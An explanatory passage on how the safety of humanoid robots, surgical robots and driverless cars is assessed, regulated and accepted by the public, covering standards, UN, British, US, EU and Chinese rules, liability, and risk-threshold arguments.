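In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without barriers. The company calls this "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot keeps a safe distance from people, not that it can safely touch them. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot detects people with new sensors and AI software, and stops or sits down if necessary. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when someone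 comes round a corner. This makes sense because a robot with its centre of mass at 0.4 metres has less than half as far to fall as it would when standing.

Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if nobody was seriously injured in that time, the formula for test miles would support only the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that serious injuries happen less than once in about 22,000 hours. The earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence of how safely a robot would work without them.

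The new design also replaces a barrier, which blocks everyone, with a detector that has to recognise people. Agility therefore needs the same kind of evidence that makers of pedestrian detectors need, including results for people who are crouching or half hidden by a shelf. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for this function, says its laboratory will check Digit's safety software and AI components before an outside body certifies them.

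### Standards for robots that balance

In September 2026 the standards most relevant to humanoids were still unpublished, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Published in February 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Final draft awaiting approval |

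Work on ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta, a robot-parts supplier involved in the work, so publication is likely around mid-2028. The standard's scope, as given in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, excludes homes and any robot whose speed and direction a remote operator alone controls.

Home humanoids come under ISO 13482, first published in 2014. BSI explains that developers of the standard had little real-world experience of service robots to draw on at the time, so it did not adequately address the hazards of particular types of robot. The same humanoid could fall under one standard while unloading boxes in a closed stockroom and another while serving customers on the shop floor.

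Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft government plan to have the standards ready by 2028. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* reports that an IEEE study group spent 18 months looking for gaps in the existing rules and asked for new test methods for stability and falls. Until such tests exist, buyers have no standard way to compare how often or how hard two humanoids fall.

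### What makers of home humanoids disclose

The International Federation of Robotics found that companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, and that most uses were still specialised and often needed a remote human operator (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026).

The company 1X began taking orders for a home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it and reported that a person in another room controlled everything she saw it do. 1X said its staff would guide the robot remotely through tasks it had not learned, with the owner's permission, and that owners could put rooms off limits and have the software blur people in the video. The company also barred the robot from picking up anything hot, heavy or sharp. That rule avoids part of the kettle problem, much as Waymo avoided freeways, but the robot still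 has to recognise that something is hot.

A remote operator can add human judgement to a robot's force limits, but transmission delays matter here as they do in remote driving. If the video and the returning command take half a second in total, a robot's hand moving at 1 m/s travels 50 centimetres before any correction reaches it. The robot therefore still needs its own force limits and way of stopping.

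The most serious public allegations concern Figure, another American maker of humanoids. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025. He claimed that Figure had dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had already cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance, and called his allegations falsehoods that it would discredit in court. Neither side's statement is a test result, but published impact measurements that included the robot's speed and the part of the body it struck would settle fairly quickly whether the robots can fracture a skull.

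Outsiders can't calculate an injury rate for home humanoids as they can for Waymo, because America's crash-reporting order covers only vehicles. They would also need to know the robots' hours of use. Videos are a poor substitute because, as Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions but not in rare, confusing ones. He quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who puts humanoids about a decade behind driverless cars in collecting and learning from their failures. iMerit sells data services to robot developers, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but his estimate is consistent with the small number of humanoids in use.

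### Patients are not bystanders

A surgical robot has to cut people, so pain thresholds are useless as limits, and ISO 10218 does not apply to medical robots. A patient accepts a risk in exchange for treatment, whereas a bystander gains nothing from a robot's presence and should face almost no risk from it. Doctors weigh the patient's risk against the illness and against surgery without the robot.

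Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale of surgical autonomy in 2017. At level 0 the surgeon controls every movement. A level 1 robot assists, for example by steadying the surgeon's hand, and a level 2 robot performs a task that the surgeon sets, such as a row of stitches. At level 3 the robot proposes plans and carries out the one the surgeon picks. At level 4 it makes medical decisions under supervision, and at level 5 it needs no surgeon. Audrey Lee and colleagues (2024) classified 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 86 per cent at level 1 and 6 per cent at level 3, the highest level any of the robots reached.

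Most such devices reach the American market after the maker shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, usually with laboratory tests and sometimes with results from patients. This process suits a tool that a surgeon controls throughout, because the surgeon's skill is part of the comparison, but it is much less suitable for a robot that makes its own decisions, since there may be nothing equivalent on sale.

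Robots in laboratories have gone further. In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot running a language-guided neural network had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without human help. It succeeded on all eight, which were outside the animals' bodies and so did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes in a row are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as

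0.05^(1/8) ≈ 69 per cent.

Some harm to patients appears only years after an operation. In 2018 Pedro Ramirez and colleagues reported a trial of surgery for early cervical cancer. After 4.5 years, 96.5 per cent of women who had open surgery were alive and free of the disease, compared with 86 per cent of those who had keyhole surgery, some of it robot-assisted. A test of the instruments' precision would not have predicted this difference, so regulators need to follow patients for years to find out whether a new kind of operation is safe.

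Stopping is also more complicated when a robot is handling a patient. A surgical robot that freezes halfway through closing an artery leaves the patient bleeding, so a surgeon has to be ready to remove the instruments and finish by hand. A care robot that loses power while lifting someone from a bed must hold its position and let a nurse lower the person manually.

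## How safe is safe enough, and who decides?

A patient can weigh the risk of a surgical robot against the illness it treats, but a cyclist who shares a street with driverless taxis has no such choice. No amount of evidence can show that the taxis will never hit anyone. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk the cyclist should bear and whether a company has shown that its cars stay within that limit.

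### Five standards

British safety law requires companies to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Under a 1949 judgment about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as broadly acceptable below one in a million and normally intolerable above one in 10,000. The yearly risk of dying on Great Britain's roads is about one in 40,000, which lies between these limits. In this range, a company has to keep looking for precautions even if its vehicles are already safer than human drivers.

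Others would accept a machine that harms fewer people than the average human driver does. This standard counts every victim equally, and rejecting a fleet that meets it means more people die. But drunk drivers, who are involved in about three in ten American road deaths, make the average easier to beat.

A stricter standard is the careful and competent driver. The law already expects this of people, so a driver who kills someone while texting cannot use being as safe as the average driver as a defence. This standard is harder to turn into a number, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover.

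The car industry's standards call for the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". This lets an assessor consider matters that an average leaves out, such as who gets hurt and who benefits. But if two assessors disagree about these, the definition does not settle who is right.

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that no average safety record is good enough on its own. A human driver owes other people a duty of care in every encounter, and someone who has driven blamelessly for 30 years is still responsible for running a red light and killing a pedestrian. Koopman and Widen want a computer driver to owe the same duty, and its manufacturer to be responsible for each crash that a reasonable driver would have avoided, however many lives its cars had saved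 elsewhere.

### A fleet that halves deaths and kills more cyclists

Suppose automated cars replace all the human drivers in a city, with these results.

| Group | Deaths a year, human drivers | Deaths a year, automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 70 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 12 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The fleet is much safer than the average human driver. Whether it is as safe as careful drivers depends on whether the assessor compares total deaths or deaths within each group of road users. If careful drivers would have killed 60 people, six of them cyclists, the fleet kills fewer people overall but three times as many cyclists.

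An assessor would judge whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable by asking what it would cost to protect the cyclists. Suppose an extra sensor would prevent eight of their deaths a year and cost £12 million a year, or £1.5 million per death prevented. The British government values preventing a death at over £2 million, so the company would have to fit the sensor. If the sensor cost £400 million a year, or £50 million per death prevented, the company could reasonably refuse.

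An assessor looking for unreasonable risk might object that cyclists bear more danger while people in cars get most of the benefit. Another might accept that imbalance to save 50 lives. Koopman and Widen would examine each of the 18 cyclists' deaths. If a reasonable driver would have avoided 11 of them, the company would have breached its duty 11 times. They treat shifting risk onto vulnerable road users as a separate reason to call a fleet unsafe.

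Regulators would struggle to notice such a shift early. A fleet that did a tenth of the city's driving would kill an average of 1.8 cyclists a year, while human drivers doing the same amount of driving would kill one. Two deaths in a year would not be unusual for either, so regulators would have to rely on injuries and near misses.

### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing automated cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They modelled hundreds of possible futures, varying how fast the cars improved, how quickly people adopted them and how human driving changed. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over 30 years.

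A simpler calculation shows which assumptions matter. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and automated cars take over half its driving as soon as they are released. Cars that are 10 per cent safer save

40,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2,000 lives a year,

and cars that are 90 per cent safer save 18,000.

| What happens | Effect of early release on lives saved |
|---|---|
| The better cars arrive in ten years under either policy | 20,000 more |
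| Without experience on the road, the better cars take 15 years | 110,000 more |
| They arrive in ten years under either policy, but early crashes lead to a two-year ban on them | 16,000 fewer |

Most of the gain in the second row comes from assuming that companies need public roads to improve their cars. If they can learn nearly as much from simulators and cars with safety drivers, waiting sacrifices far less of that gain. The third row depends on how the public reacts, which is very hard to predict.

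In practice, nobody could confirm before release that a car had met the permissive threshold. By the method in RAND's earlier report, a car that is 10 per cent safer would need to drive about 22 billion miles to show it in its death rate. The choice would therefore be whether to release cars that their makers believe are slightly safer. A country that waits can still save lives in other ways, such as lower speed limits and better automatic braking.

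The argument for early release is strong for a fleet that has already shown large reductions in injuries, as Waymo's has on city streets, but much weaker for a new fleet with no safety record.

### What the law requires

| Rules | Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Not in force; countries may object until the end of January 2027 |
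| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | No unreasonable risk | Adopted in June 2026, but has no effect until countries put it into their own law |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, with safer roads overall | Passed; safety principles published in draft |
| US federal vehicle law | No standard for automated driving; recalls for unreasonable risk | Work on a driving standard at the earliest stage |
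| EU Machinery Regulation | Essential health and safety requirements | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, data quality and human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| China | Government approval, with national rules that build on the UN text | Limited approvals and local pilots |

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers need an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life. They must prove that their test tools, including simulators, are credible, and must monitor and report how the vehicles perform after release. Each vehicle must also record safety data.

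The manufacturer brings its evidence together in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the rules set no numerical limits. They require, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and leave the authorities to judge the evidence. According to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on the vehicle regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

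The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to two treaties. Regulation 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement, including Britain, Japan and the EU countries, which recognise one another's vehicle approvals. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will then bind every member that has neither objected nor opted out of applying it when it takes effect. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement, under which each country decides what to put into its own law. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text as it stands.

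According to GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 Britain identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment method. Japan asked how the rules should treat systems in which one neural network does all the driving, since investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash.

### Britain's ten principles

Britain has gone furthest in choosing a standard openly. The Automated Vehicles Act requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, proposes ten. A self-driving vehicle should:

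1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. anticipate hazards and respond to them
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with everyone on the road, especially the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. operate only within its design limits
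10. suit the territory where it drives

The sixth principle would count against the fleet that killed 80 per cent more cyclists, although "disproportionate" leaves room for argument.

The department rejected a numerical target such as "x per cent fewer collisions". Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results, some local police data are unreliable, and crash figures arrive only after the cars have been approved for the road. It also decided against a standard higher than "careful and competent", because nobody had defined one and it could delay cars that would save lives. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the proposed standard was too low for machines that never get tired.

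Assessors will judge behaviour, much as driving examiners do. The department believes that the roads will become safer if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver. That inference is weaker for machines than for people, because a driving test reveals less about a machine than about a person. The Act requires annual monitoring, which is meant to catch what the tests miss, but it begins only after the vehicles are released.

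### The American approach

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none covers how well an automated system drives. NHTSA instead collects crash reports, investigates, and can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, which is how California could bar Waymo from its freeways. *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 a council committee in Washington, D.C., voted down a bill to allow driverless taxis.

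Most of the current federal rulemaking removes obstacles for cars without a driver's seat. In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will drive. According to *Federal vehicle safety at midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, these cars must still meet the same stopping distances. But the standard does not cover whether the car brakes when it should, which NHTSA treats as a separate question.

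NHTSA plans to define the driving skills that automated cars need, with objective and repeatable tests for each. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) casts doubt on that date because NHTSA has yet to propose a rule. With objective tests, a manufacturer would know for certain whether its car complies, but could also tune the car to pass them. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is taking public comments until July 2027. In June 2026 it withdrew an earlier plan for a voluntary safety programme, which industry had shown little interest in joining and safety groups thought too weak.

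Congress has considered requiring safety cases. The BUILD America 250 Act would require manufacturers of driverless trucks to show that their vehicles perform at least as safely as human-driven ones. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026 (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). The wider SELF DRIVE Act would cover cars, override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels. It passed a House subcommittee in February (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026), but the full committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on it by June. A third bill, introduced in July, would set national standards to stop driverless cars from obstructing emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker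 targets robotaxis*, 2026).

None of these bills has become law. The House transportation bill was still in dispute in mid-November, when campaigners petitioned Democrats to abandon it (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

### Europe's machinery rules and China

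In the EU, authorities approve cars before sale, but manufacturers of most other machines assess their own products. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines that contain them. A warehouse robot that uses a neural network to detect people could fall under this rule, although "self-evolving" is an awkward description of a network that stops learning before release.

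The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle-approval law.

China also requires government approval before sale. In December 2025, its industry ministry conditionally approved two models, from Changan and BAIC, that drive themselves on specified roads with a driver ready to take over. Driverless taxis operate under local permits. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working group that China's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

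### Who checks the evidence?

The developer has the most information about how safe its machine is, including the code, the sensor recordings and records of near misses that never appear in crash reports. But it also has a product to release, and unless the law intervenes, it sets its own safety thresholds. Waymo, for example, does not publish its thresholds.

An outside assessor can question the engineers and ask for raw data, within the limits of its contract. The company being assessed usually pays the assessor and may be able to choose a more lenient one next time. The public often sees only a certificate, which may cover the company's procedures and not the safety of its cars, as TÜV SÜD's certificate for Waymo did.

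A state authority can compel a company to hand over evidence and can refuse approval. To use these powers well, it needs engineers who understand the system. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about the flight control function involved to assess it independently. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

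Mutual recognition lets a small country rely on the expertise of a well-staffed foreign authority. When Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities in the draft of Regulation 185 applied to countries that accept another's approval, Britain's representative replied that they applied only to the authority that grants it. But a manufacturer could also look for the least demanding authority, and its cars could then drive in every country that accepts the approval.

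American regulators have strong powers after a crash but see little beforehand, and they depend on companies to report honestly. In 2024, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report about an incident in which one of its cars dragged a woman, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Regulators would depend less on a company's account if they could inspect the safety case and the vehicle's recordings directly.

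### Who is liable?

Official acceptance does not usually protect a company from being sued. Under US law, meeting a federal vehicle standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability. But to prove that a product is defective, victims may need experts to examine millions of lines of code or a neural network, which can cost more than the claim is worth. Under Koopman and Widen's proposal, a court would ask only whether the car drove as a reasonable person would have, as it does with human drivers. That would make ordinary claims much easier, though courts would still need to decide what a reasonable driver would have done in some very unusual situations.

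Criminal blame has fallen on individuals more readily than on companies. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, although the NTSB had also blamed Uber's safety culture.

Britain separates compensation from blame. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. A 2024 law protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drove itself. It also makes a company answerable to the regulator for the car's driving, and makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information.

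The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts may presume that a product is defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. In Shenzhen, in southern China, a rule adopted in 2022 requires the owner or manager of a fully driverless car to pay for accident damage first, and lets them claim against the manufacturer afterwards if a defect caused the accident.

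Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but only to the extent that they expect to pay for it. It cannot replace a decision about whether a machine is safe enough to release, because a court considers the case only after someone has been hurt.

### What will the public accept?

People tend to expect self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. In a 2019 study, Peng Liu and colleagues asked about 500 people in China which death rates they would accept, asking some about human-driven cars and others about self-driving ones. To be accepted, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found one reason in American surveys published in 2021. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

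People's views on how much risk is acceptable depend on who bears it. In surveys that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported in 2016, most respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but they would rather ride in a car that protected its passengers. If companies design for their customers' preferences, pedestrians and cyclists need a regulator to represent them.

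*Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) reports on six workshops in which Britain's Department for Transport had members of the public discuss the "careful and competent" standard. Support was moderate, and rose when participants understood that the standard is higher than average driving. Many found the phrase ambiguous. In an earlier government consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the standard and 39 per cent opposed it, but people who answer consultations are not a representative sample.

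All these studies measure opinions about cars that most participants had never used. People who live among robotaxis may come to trust them, or may lose patience after seeing one obstruct an ambulance. Passengers who pay to ride accept the risk for themselves, but their choice is little evidence of whether cyclists accept it.

People on the street may want to know which cars are driving themselves. Japan told a UN working group in October 2026 that about 70 per cent of people surveyed in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany supported some visible sign. NHTSA proposed cyan lights for automated vehicles the same month (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*).
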